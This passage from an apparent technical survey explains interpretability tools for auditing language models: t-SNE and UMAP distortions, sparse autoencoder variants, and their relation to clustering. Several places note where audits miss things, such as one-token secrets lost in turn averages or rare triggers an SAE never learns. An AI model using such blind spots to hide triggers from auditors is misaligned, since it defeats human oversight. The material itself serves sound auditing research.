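The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP can handle much larger datasets than t-SNE and arguably keeps more of the data's overall arrangement.

A low perplexity or a small k shows fine detail and tends to split the data into many small clumps, while high values merge them. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* warns that the number of clusters in a t-SNE plot can change a lot with the perplexity. The user therefore partly chooses how many clusters appear, as with k in k-means.

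### Atlases and plots of dictionary vectors

"Activation Atlas" (2019) shows noodles in the synthetic pictures for cells that favoured "wok" over "frying pan". Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan changed the classifier's answer to "wok", which confirmed that the classifier was using noodles as a shortcut, something the pictures had only suggested. A cell's picture can mislead because it represents an average of activations that are close on the page but may not be close in the original space.

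For sparse autoencoders, researchers often plot the dictionary vectors, so that each dot is a latent instead of a token. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used UMAP to compare two SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, one trained to reconstruct activations and one also trained to preserve the model's output. In one small region of the plot, the first SAE had separate latents for "killed by", "directed by" and "posted by", while the second SAE's latents responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. The plot led the researchers to a real difference in how finely the two dictionaries divided the same words.

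Another region, in layer 10, contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only two from the other. Some of these latents were interpretable, but the group had no common theme. Braun and colleagues went back to the original space and found that the vectors all pointed away from a single direction, the one in which the activations varied most. Nearly all of that variation came from unusual activations at the very start of each text. When they replaced the component along this direction at every later position with values from other texts, the model's output barely changed, so the model made little use of the direction. The region reflected a real geometric pattern, but it didn't correspond to a concept that an auditor could name.

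The meaning of a dot's position depends on the data used to make the plot. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) maps 36,864 latents of SmolLM2, a small open model, according to explanations that GPT-5-mini wrote from each latent's top 16 contexts. Neighbours on this map have similar explanations, which is convenient for browsing, but their dictionary vectors may point in quite different directions. A latent with a wrong explanation will also be in the wrong place on the map.

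### Distances, sizes and false islands

The gaps between islands are the least reliable part of a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues trace this to the formula for p(j|i). Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the affinities and the plot stay the same.

The silhouette score measures separation by comparing a, a point's average distance to its own group, with b, its average distance to the nearest other group. It equals (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. If points are 1 apart within a group and 10 apart across two groups, the score is 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance puts points in the same group 100.0 apart and points in different groups 100.5 apart. The score falls to 0.005, but t-SNE draws exactly the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues proved that any t-SNE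 plot with clear clusters could equally have come from data in which the clusters are arbitrarily weak. They also made a weakly clustered version of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and the plots of the two datasets were hard to tell apart.

This property can also be useful, because random noise in thousands of dimensions adds about the same amount to every squared distance, and ignoring that added constant can reveal weak groups under the noise. The copied dataset kept the order of each point's neighbours, so its groups were real but faint, and an auditor may well want to see them. However, a wide gap in the plot is not evidence of a sharp division in the model.

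Adding a constant C to every squared distance between points doesn't change which grouping is best under k-means. With n points and k groups, it raises the k-means error of every possible grouping by the same amount, C(n − k)/2. Running k-means on the original activations is therefore not enough, and the auditor has to look at the distances themselves.

Plots can also show false islands. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart, and so had no groups, then changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced strikingly different pictures, and UMAP was also very unstable on the same data. The researchers designed these changes to distort the plots, and ordinary noise would probably not produce the same shapes. Still, distances between points with thousands of coordinates are often nearly equal, so small differences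 can have a large effect. In another test, t-SNE correctly separated 400 points into two groups until the researchers added one point at the overall mean. This point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two islands disappeared. The added point affected UMAP less.

The area of an island doesn't indicate how varied its members are, because both methods adjust their scale to each point's surroundings. A tight group and a loose group with the same number of members can therefore take up similar space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists the loss of density differences as a known fault of these plots.

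The same adjustment hides outliers because it gives every point neighbours, even a point that is far from all the others. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in. An auditor using t-SNE to look for a few strange activations could miss them.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) presents a t-SNE plot of activations from a model trained on poker, with each hand coloured by rank. Hands of the same rank lie close together, which is fair evidence that similar activations go with similar ranks. But pairs form several separate islands, and the paper suggests that the model has learned finer distinctions among pairs. It may have, but a low perplexity can also split one continuous group into islands. Repeating the plot at several perplexities and measuring the gaps between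 the islands in the original activation space would help to decide between these explanations.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued over these plots for longer than AI researchers have, because t-SNE and UMAP are standard tools for displaying the gene activity of individual cells. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, called the plots counter-productive even for exploration. They found that, on average, at most about 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours were still among its 30 nearest after plotting. They also cited a theoretical result that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. When they placed uniformly random points on a UMAP layout already fitted to real cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells. An auditor who adds new activations to an existing map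 could likewise see structure that the activations don't have.

Chari and Pachter also built a method that fits any data into a chosen outline, such as an elephant. On two measures of how well a plot preserves distances, the elephant plot did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but argued that it tests for something the plots were never meant to preserve. They instead counted how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot were of the same type. The figure was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and below 62% for the elephant and for two-dimensional PCA. Fewer than 40% of the neighbours in the plot were exact neighbours in the original space, but most of the others were close by in that space. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured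 these methods, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the plots distort distances and advise against using them for further calculations. They recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the original data. This advice seems right, but a high score on known cell types doesn't show that an unlabelled island in a plot is a real group, and the interesting islands in an open-ended audit have no labels.

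Some of the checking can be automated. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a test for unreliable placements, and Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) compared apparent "lobes" of related SAE latents with what random geometry would produce. Such tests can show that a group exists in the original space, but not that it means anything. The 593 latents in GPT-2 small shared a direction, but researchers had to read the latents' examples and alter the activations to learn that the direction hardly mattered.

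## How sparse autoencoders split activations into parts

K-means needs a separate cluster for every combination of concepts, such as flattery in French, but an SAE can build these combinations from parts it also uses for other tokens.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, which has one number for each latent, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on GPT-4, give the basic version in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*:

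z = ReLU(E(x − b) + β)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. D is the dictionary, with one column per latent. Each row of the matrix E produces a reading for one latent, β shifts the readings up or down, and b is an offset, similar to the mean that centring subtracts. Training adjusts E, D, b and β by gradient descent on a large sample of activations, to reduce the loss

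L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the activation of each latent, so using a latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction.

Take the toy activation (4, 2, 2) for flattering French again, with the same dictionary: (1, 0, 1) for French, (1, 1, 0) for flattery, (0, 1, 1) for recipes and (0, 0, 1) for legal language. Suppose b and β are zero and each row of E is a third of the matching dictionary vector. The reading for French is (4 + 2)/3 = 2. The readings for flattery, recipes and legal language are 2, 1.33 and 0.67. The first two are exactly right, but the text contains no recipes or legal language. Those readings are interference from the overlapping dictionary vectors. The SAE has to remove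 them, and there are several ways to do it:

| Rule applied to the readings | Code | Reconstruction of (4, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 2, 1.33, 0.67) | (4, 3.33, 4) |
| ReLU after subtracting 1.33 | (0.67, 0.67, 0, 0) | (1.33, 0.67, 0.67) |
| Keep the two largest (TopK) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 2) |
| Keep readings above 1.5 (JumpReLU) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 2) |

Subtracting 1.33 from every reading removes the false ones but also lowers the true ones by the same amount. Training could compensate by tripling the encoder's weights and subtracting 4, which gives the correct code for this activation. But the same mixture at half strength, (2, 1, 1), would then give a code of all zeros.

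### From the L1 penalty to Matryoshka SAEs

The L1 penalty also makes codes smaller than the true values, which researchers call shrinkage. If a latent's true strength is s and its dictionary vector has length 1, the code z that minimises (s − z)² + λz is z = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 2 comes out as 1.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the penalty favours smaller values even when the same latents are active. Doubling every dictionary vector and halving every code would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training usually holds each dictionary vector at length 1.

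Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. The user then sets L0 directly, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. In the toy example, TopK with k = 2 also gets the half-strength mixture right, because it compares readings with one another rather than with a fixed threshold.

However, TopK uses the same number of latents for every token. Suppose a token of plain French has the readings (2, 1, 1, 1), and a token that combines French, flattery and recipes has (2.7, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3). With k = 2, TopK must keep a false reading for the first token and drop a true one for the second. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch. For these two tokens, it keeps the four largest readings, one from the first and three from the second. In a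 trained SAE, some tokens used one latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gave each latent its own learned threshold. Its JumpReLU function sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. The loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. If λ = 1 and dropping a latent of strength 2 would add 4 to the squared error, dropping it would lower the penalty by only 1, so the latent stays at full strength.

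The thresholds are hard to train because gradient descent depends on how the loss changes when a threshold moves slightly, and for most activations it doesn't change at all. Averaged over many activations, though, the loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the slope of this average loss from the readings that fell within a narrow window around each threshold.

Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction target instead. An ordinary SAE can save a latent by using one vector for "comma", which already implies "punctuation mark", so the general latent may stop responding to commas. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) counter this by choosing a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … and adding up the errors

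Σₘ ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m latents)‖²

The first few latents are trained to reconstruct every activation without the later ones, which favours general concepts. Later latents can then add detail. The overall reconstruction is slightly worse than an ordinary SAE's.

None of the other variants was clearly best in reconstruction tests. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations of Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK at the same L0. On two smaller models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but on Gemma 2 2B it preserved the model's predictions better only at the lowest L0 tested. BatchTopK is more convenient because the user sets the average L0 directly, whereas JumpReLU users must try several values of λ. Randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU and TopK SAEs were about equally interpretable, so the choice between them probably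 matters less to an auditor than the settings they share.

### Dictionary size, L0 and training text

The user chooses the number of latents before training. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. Without countermeasures, as many as 90% of the latents in their large SAEs were dead, meaning they had not responded to any of the last 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents by starting each row of E as a copy of its dictionary vector and by training dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead.

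Even this SAE left out a lot of what GPT-4 uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

It isn't clear that more latents are always better. Larger SAEs generally did better on Gao and colleagues' own measures of quality, which included whether simple explanations fitted the latents. But in their work on Matryoshka SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues cite evidence that larger dictionaries often do worse in practical use. They also cite a test in which doubling the dictionary's size produced new concepts in only about a third of the latents, while the rest resembled latents in the smaller dictionary. They note that the usual advice is to train several sizes and evaluate each, which takes a lot of compute.

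L0 affects both which concepts the latents represent and how accurate the reconstruction is. If French and flattery often occur together and L0 is too low to use a latent for each, a single latent for the mixture reduces the error most. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that a low L0 mixes correlated features in this way, and that a high L0 also produces mixtures. It concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. A latent labelled "flattery" may therefore also represent whatever usually accompanies flattery in the training text.

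The training text also determines where the SAE is accurate. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations for only the assistant's turns in a public collection of chat transcripts. At layer 21, the relative error was 0.088 on assistant turns but 0.272 on user turns. Adding user turns to the training data reduced the error on user turns to 0.101 and left the error on assistant turns unchanged. An auditor looking for a trigger in users' messages would need an SAE trained on such messages.

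### The link to k-means

*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) describes k-means as the case of sparse coding in which every code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If that one entry can take other values, the code can represent a direction at different strengths. For example, the activations (2, 1, 1) and (6, 3, 3) could represent flattering French text at two strengths. A k-means cluster containing both would represent them by their mean, (4, 2, 2), with a total squared error of 12. A single vector (2, 1, 1), used at strengths 1 and 3, reconstructs both exactly. If a code can have several nonzero entries, French and flattery can have separate vectors.

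Aharon and colleagues' algorithm, K-SVD, covers the whole range between clustering and sparse coding. Like Lloyd's procedure for k-means, it alternates between two steps:

1. With the dictionary fixed, find a code for each example that uses at most k dictionary vectors.
2. Update the dictionary vectors one at a time. For each vector, take the examples that use it, subtract what the other vectors contribute, and find the direction and strengths that best fit the remainder.

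With k = 1, each example is approximated by a single vector multiplied by a strength. If every strength must also be 1, the best choice for each vector is the mean of the examples that use it, and K-SVD becomes k-means.

A TopK SAE with k = 1 also represents each activation by one vector with a free strength, and its encoder can reproduce the regions of k-means exactly. The squared distance from x to a centre c is

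‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(c·x − ‖c‖²/2)

Since ‖x‖² is the same for every centre, the centre nearest to x has the largest c·x − ‖c‖²/2. This expression has the form of an encoder reading, with c as the row of E and −‖c‖²/2 as the shift. In the earlier six-point example, the final centres were (2, 2) and (10, 2). Token C, at (4, 2), has readings of 8 and −8 for these centres, so k-means assigns it to (2, 2). K-means then replaces the 8 with a 1, while an SAE would use the 8 as the strength.

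*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to larger k using spline theory, which describes a network as a function made of linear pieces. Each possible set of active latents defines a region of activation space. Within a region, the SAE's output is a fixed linear function of x plus a constant, whereas k-means returns the same point for the whole region. An SAE can also have far more regions than latents. With four latents and k = 2, it can have up to six regions, and with 32,768 latents and k = 128, it can have up to about 10³⁶². K-means has only one region per centre.

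All these regions share one dictionary, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Budd and colleagues proved that the most accurate piecewise method of this kind divides the space much as k-means does and then runs a separate PCA in each region. In a small test on 100 points in three clusters, TopK SAEs had a lower error than k-means but a higher one than k-means with one PCA direction per region. With separate PCAs, however, the first number in one region's code is unrelated to the first number in another's, so an auditor would have to label each region's directions separately. An SAE latent has the same vector in every region, although the theorem doesn't show that this vector matches a concept.

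Making an SAE wider and sparser can also cause the same problem as using too many centres in k-means. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing any structure.

K-SVD has an advantage over an SAE because it solves a separate problem to find each code, while an SAE computes the code in one pass with a nearly linear encoder (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In the toy example, once a solver had used French and flattery, nothing would be left for recipes to explain, so the solver would not need a threshold to reject the false reading. But solving for every code is slow, and Aharon and colleagues' image dictionary had only 441 vectors, trained on 11,000 small patches. For language models, *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) reports that K-SVD often takes too much computation to be practical,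 and instead computes the codes with a fixed procedure and trains only the dictionary.

### A tiny SAE as a clustering method

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents to list the kinds of step a reasoning model takes, such as checking a result or backtracking. They averaged the activations over each sentence of the model's written reasoning and trained TopK SAEs on the averages, assuming that one to three categories describe most sentences. They call this "subspace clustering".

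The dictionary has far fewer latents than the activations have dimensions (1,536 in one of the smaller models), so it can't separate thousands of overlapping features. It picks out the few directions that best account for differences between sentences. A sentence can belong to more than one category, unlike in k-means. When Venhoff and colleagues later needed a single category at each position, they used the strongest latent, which turned the code into a partition.

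To label a category, they gave a language model 100 of its strongest sentences and 100 random ones, which reduces the risk that the label fits only the strongest. They chose the dictionary's size by trying ten sizes at each of six layers in nine models. Language-model judges scored how well the labels fitted, how completely the categories covered the sentences, and how distinct the categories were. The score rose with size and had an elbow at 10 to 20 categories, and the final dictionaries had between 5 and 15. Schubert's objection to elbows applies here, so these numbers aren't good evidence of how many kinds of reasoning step the models have. The labels look sound, since 14 of the 15 for one model matched a label a person had written.

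The categories were also useful for changing behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues trained a steering vector for each category and added these vectors to the activations of the base model, which had no reasoning training. This closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had been trained on another model's reasoning. The result supports the categories more than the SAE's own directions, because the steering vectors were trained separately rather than taken from the SAE.

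An auditor could read 15 categories in a few minutes. But a secret that affected one sentence in ten thousand would add so little to the total error that the autoencoder would probably not learn a latent for it.

### One code for a chunk or a turn

A token-level SAE produces a separate code for every token. With an L0 of 128, a 500-token reply has 64,000 active latents to look through, counting repeats. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes this as a practical problem for researchers, who typically start from a transcript of worrying behaviour and look for important latents. Many of the latents they find are "boring" because they respond to syntax or particular words.

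Der and colleagues averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, so a 500-token reply has about 128 active latents in total. Averaging favours properties that persist. If a flattery feature has a strength of 2 on all 500 tokens, its average is still 2, while a comma feature with a strength of 10 on only five tokens averages 0.1.

In one of the transcripts, a chatbot wrote that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The strongest token-level latents concerned digits and arithmetic, and none indicated a mistake. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues picked this example for its contrast, but they also ran comparisons on 2,000 turns. A language-model judge preferred the turn-averaged labels to the labels of the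 strongest token-level latents as a description of the turn in 79.7% of comparisons. When the judge had to pick out the right turn from ten using only the labels, it was correct 95.0% of the time with token-level labels and 73.9% with turn-averaged labels.

The preference for turn averages depends partly on the judge. It ranged from 67.8% to 84.4% with other models and prompt formats, except for one format in which the judge chose almost at random. Turn averages also scored higher when the labels were compared numerically with a summary of the turn, but only by 0.663 to 0.617.

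Averaging can hide brief signals from an audit. A secret that shows in the activations of only one token out of 500 loses 99.8% of its strength in the average. An auditor can't look for it by applying the turn-averaged SAE to single tokens, because its reconstructions of them were less accurate than a list of zeros. Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which half the latents reconstruct the turn's average and all of them together reconstruct each token. It was nearly as accurate as the specialised SAEs on both tasks, but the judge rated its labels as much worse descriptions of a turn than theirs.

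In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They used a billion tokens of ordinary text and gave every SAE 65,536 latents and an average L0 of 128. In random samples of 1,000 latents, 34.8% of latents from the SAE that reconstructed chunk averages represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% from a token-level BatchTopK SAE.

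Wang and colleagues also tested whether latents for reasoning steps depended on familiar words. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" has the word but no backtracking. A token-level SAE was best at detecting reasoning steps in the original texts, which included such cues. When the cues were removed, the chunk-level SAE's backtracking latent detected 66% of the passages that contained backtracking, while the token-level SAEs' latents detected fewer than 5%. This difference matters for auditing because an auditor can't know in advance what words a model will use when it does something unwanted.

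A second version, Cross-Chunk, is trained to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. It was the best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. The right passage was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. But a password that appears once in a document does little to help predict the next passage, so Cross-Chunk training would tend to discard it.

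## What each method assumes about the shape of activations

Clustering assigns each activation to a region of activation space, while sparse dictionary learning breaks it into a few components. The more useful method for an auditor depends on how concepts are arranged in that space, and auditors rarely know this beforehand.

### Ten colours, two languages and five grammatical roles

Rumbelow illustrates the limits of Exemplar Partitioning using colour words that also differ in language and grammatical role. Suppose there are ten colours, two languages and five roles, and the model has a separate direction for each of these 17 values, all at right angles. The activation for a colour word is the sum of its colour direction with a weight of 3, its language direction with a weight of 2 and its role direction with a weight of 1.

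A dictionary of 17 vectors can rebuild every such activation exactly from three of its vectors. One of the 17 is active on every French word and on no English word, so an auditor can label it "French". A partition that keeps the same distinctions needs a region for each combination, or 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 regions. The French words are spread across 50 of these regions. If the words also came in four levels of formality, the dictionary would need 21 vectors and the partition 400 regions.

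An auditor could recover the direction for French from the partition by subtracting the average of all 100 centroids from the average of the 50 French ones, since the colours and roles would cancel. But the auditor would need to suspect already that French matters.

Using fewer regions doesn't solve the problem. The squared distance between two activations is 18 if their colours differ, plus 8 if their languages differ, plus 2 if their roles differ. With a limit of 1 on the squared distance, leader clustering finds all 100 combinations. A limit of 5 merges the roles and leaves 20 regions. A limit of 12 also merges the languages and leaves ten regions, one per colour. Rumbelow describes the same order in Exemplar Partitioning, where a coarse region collects activations that share their heaviest feature and finer thresholds split it by progressively lighter features.

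With a limit of 22, the regions almost separate the words by language. If a French red word opens the first region and an English blue word opens the second, the first region contains all the French words except the blue ones, plus the English red ones. It is 90% French, but the exceptions depend on which words came first.

K-means with two centres would instead split the words exactly by language. That split lowers the squared error by 2 per activation, while splitting the colours into two groups lowers it by only 0.9, because the colour differences are spread over ten directions. With ten centres, however, the lowest error comes from one region per colour, and again no region corresponds to French. The heaviest-first order therefore comes from using a distance threshold, but neither kind of partition has a region for French at a resolution that also separates the colours.

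Rumbelow's colour prompts, such as "40 (blue) red", gave the same result in a real model, where no region stood for a bracketed colour on its own. There were 50 prompts for each of six ordered colour pairs. Agreement between the regions and the pairs, measured by the adjusted Rand index (1 is perfect, about 0 is chance), was 0.99 with seven regions but 0.46 with 29, where the regions had probably begun to split by the number at the start of the prompt. An auditor who didn't know about the six pairs would have no obvious reason to stop at seven regions.

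In a second version, yellow appeared only in brackets. A coarse setting gave two regions, one for red and one for blue. A finer setting gave four, one for each combination of final colour and bracketed colour. Yellow split both original regions but never had its own, like French in the example.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for methods that describe activations by nearby landmarks. The result assumes that the landmarks are themselves possible activations, and that every activation contains a second property that adds a length of at least δ at right angles to the first. If the landmarks cover the activations to within a distance ε, no landmark can be closer than δ − ε to a pure example of the first property. In the colour example, language and role together add √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, so no exemplar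 can come closer than that to pure red. The proof doesn't cover the centroid of a large mixed region, which need not be a possible activation, and this is why averaging could recover French.

### Circles and other curved features

The dictionary's advantage depends on each concept having its own direction, but Joshua Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models place the days of the week on a circle in a plane. A single direction can't represent this arrangement, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours but would be at opposite ends of a line.

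An SAE can represent the circle in more than one way. Its codes can't be negative, so it needs at least three vectors to reach every point, such as three spaced 120 degrees apart. If the first points at Monday, then Tuesday, which is 51 degrees further round, is 1.07 of the first vector plus 0.90 of the second. This solution is compact, but the second and third vectors don't correspond to any day. The SAE can also use seven vectors, one per day. Each is easy to label, but nothing in the SAE shows that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Bhalla and colleagues call the compact solution capture, and they call it tiling when separate latents cover separate parts of a shape.

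To see which solution SAEs use, Bhalla and colleagues first looked for shapes in the activations of layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model. They wrote prompts that varied one property at a time, such as "They are {age} years old", and plotted the last token's activations with PCA. Ages and temperatures lay along lines, days on a circle, years on a helix and colours on a curved bowl. When they moved an activation step by step from the centre of one day's examples to the centre of the next day's, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model uses at least some of this arrangement.

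Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five types on 500 million tokens and picked out, one at a time, the latents that best reconstructed each shape. The reconstructions kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied, so the SAEs had not captured it compactly. Many latents also overlapped, so the SAEs had not divided the shape cleanly into separate regions either. They call this mixture of the two approaches "dilution". For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which activated every ten years, and others for the decade.

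In a test with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs captured the shapes best at an L0 of about 4. A lower L0 forced unrelated shapes to share latents, and a higher L0 spread each shape over redundant latents. An auditor of a real model can't tune L0 this way, because the shapes are unknown and different shapes probably need different L0 values.

Dilution also makes it harder to test a latent by steering. If the days lie on a circle of radius 1, adding Wednesday's vector to a Monday activation gives a point in the direction of Tuesday instead of Wednesday. The point is also 25% too far from the centre, where the model never produces activations.

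The pieces can sometimes be put back together. Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each latent was on or off and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to the records:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is on and −1 if it is off, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is on. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be on together and negative if they exclude each other. Seven latents for seven days would have strong negative couplings, so the method looks for strong couplings of either sign. In a small comparison of three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three groups clearly, while the similarity of the dictionary vectors did not.

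The same procedure recovered known groups of latents without labels and found a new group for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. An auditor reading one latent at a time could easily have missed that the latents in this new group formed a scale. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the grouping unreliable because many latents respond to parts of several shapes, and they describe it as a workaround until better methods exist.

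### Triangles of belief

Some shapes could represent a model's uncertainty. If a model tracks the probabilities that a passage is in the first, second or third person, the three numbers must add up to 1, so their possible combinations fill a triangle. Each corner represents certainty, and the centre represents equal odds. Earlier researchers had found such shapes, called simplices, in small transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by processes with known hidden states.

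*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) combined clustering with sparse dictionary learning to look for simplices in the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Levinson clustered the dictionary vectors of an existing SAE with 16,384 latents, using a version of k-means that represents each cluster by a low-dimensional subspace instead of a centre. Levinson then used a neural network to try to fit a simplex to each cluster's contribution to the activations. Thirteen clusters, each with 4 to 26 latents, were good candidates.

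A group of latents can fill a triangle without encoding a mixture, because each latent covers a different area. Levinson therefore tested whether an activation's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. Five of the 13 groups passed near the corners or in the interior, and two passed in both places. Levinson also assembled three comparison groups from random latents, and none passed in either place.

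This test is fairly lenient, since it uses several numbers for the triangle and only one for the alternative. Comparing the triangle with all the group's latents together would better show whether the triangle itself adds anything. Steering gave weaker evidence. The best group, which seemed to represent grammatical person, scored 0.419, but the random groups scored up to 0.358. A judge also could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Levinson calls the results preliminary, and for now they are mainly a source of hypotheses.

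### The geometry built into each encoder

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE's encoder determines which concepts it can find. A latent's receptive field is the set of activations on which it is active, and the shape of this set depends on the encoder. A latent can match one concept and nothing else only if the concept fits that shape.

In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances 1, 2 and 3. A latent with a threshold of 1.5 responds to the second and third, and no single latent can respond to the second alone. In a TopK SAE, only the k latents with the largest values are active, which produces wedge-shaped receptive fields that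 suit concepts that differ in angle. Using a fixed k also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent responds to all of a concept's examples and nothing else. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. In a second test, the clusters occupied 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other types of SAE used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

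They also designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two restrictions. It measures the squared distance from an activation to each prototype in a set, then gives a few of the closest prototypes non-zero weights that add up to 1. In the two-dimensional test, its best latents scored 1 for both clusters. On DinoV2 activations for ten classes of photograph, it had the most specific latents of the four SAE types, including perfect detectors for four classes.

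SpaDE is close to clustering. If its scaling parameter is large enough, it gives weight only to the nearest prototype and produces the same code as k-means. The tests also favoured this kind of method because every example belonged to just one concept, a limitation that Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. When concepts overlap, SpaDE has the same difficulty as a partition of the colour words, and the proof about landmarks applies to it.

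An SAE can preserve geometry other than the kind it presupposes. Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs reconstructed most of the variation in Llama's activations, including the curved shapes, although they split those shapes across many latents. The encoder seems to determine which concepts get their own latent, and this matters a great deal to an auditor who reads one label at a time.

### Regions with their own directions

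A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) combines the two descriptions by giving each region a set of directions. Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described the model in 1996, and Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. An activation from region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centroid, the columns of Wₖ are its main directions of variation, z gives the position along them, and ε is noise. The numbers in z follow a standard normal distribution, and the noise is independent in each coordinate, with variances Ψ. Each region is therefore a stretched Gaussian cloud, and the density of all activations is

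p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

where πₖ is region k's share of the activations. An activation belongs mainly to the region most likely to have produced it. This need not be the region with the nearest centroid, because a distant activation may lie along a direction in which another region is stretched.

With one region per colour, an MFA could describe the colour words using 60 vectors. Each of the ten regions would need a centroid, one direction for the difference between French and English, and four directions for the five roles. This is fewer than the partition's 100 regions but more than the dictionary's 17 vectors. The direction for the difference between French and English would appear ten times, once in each region, with nothing to connect the copies.

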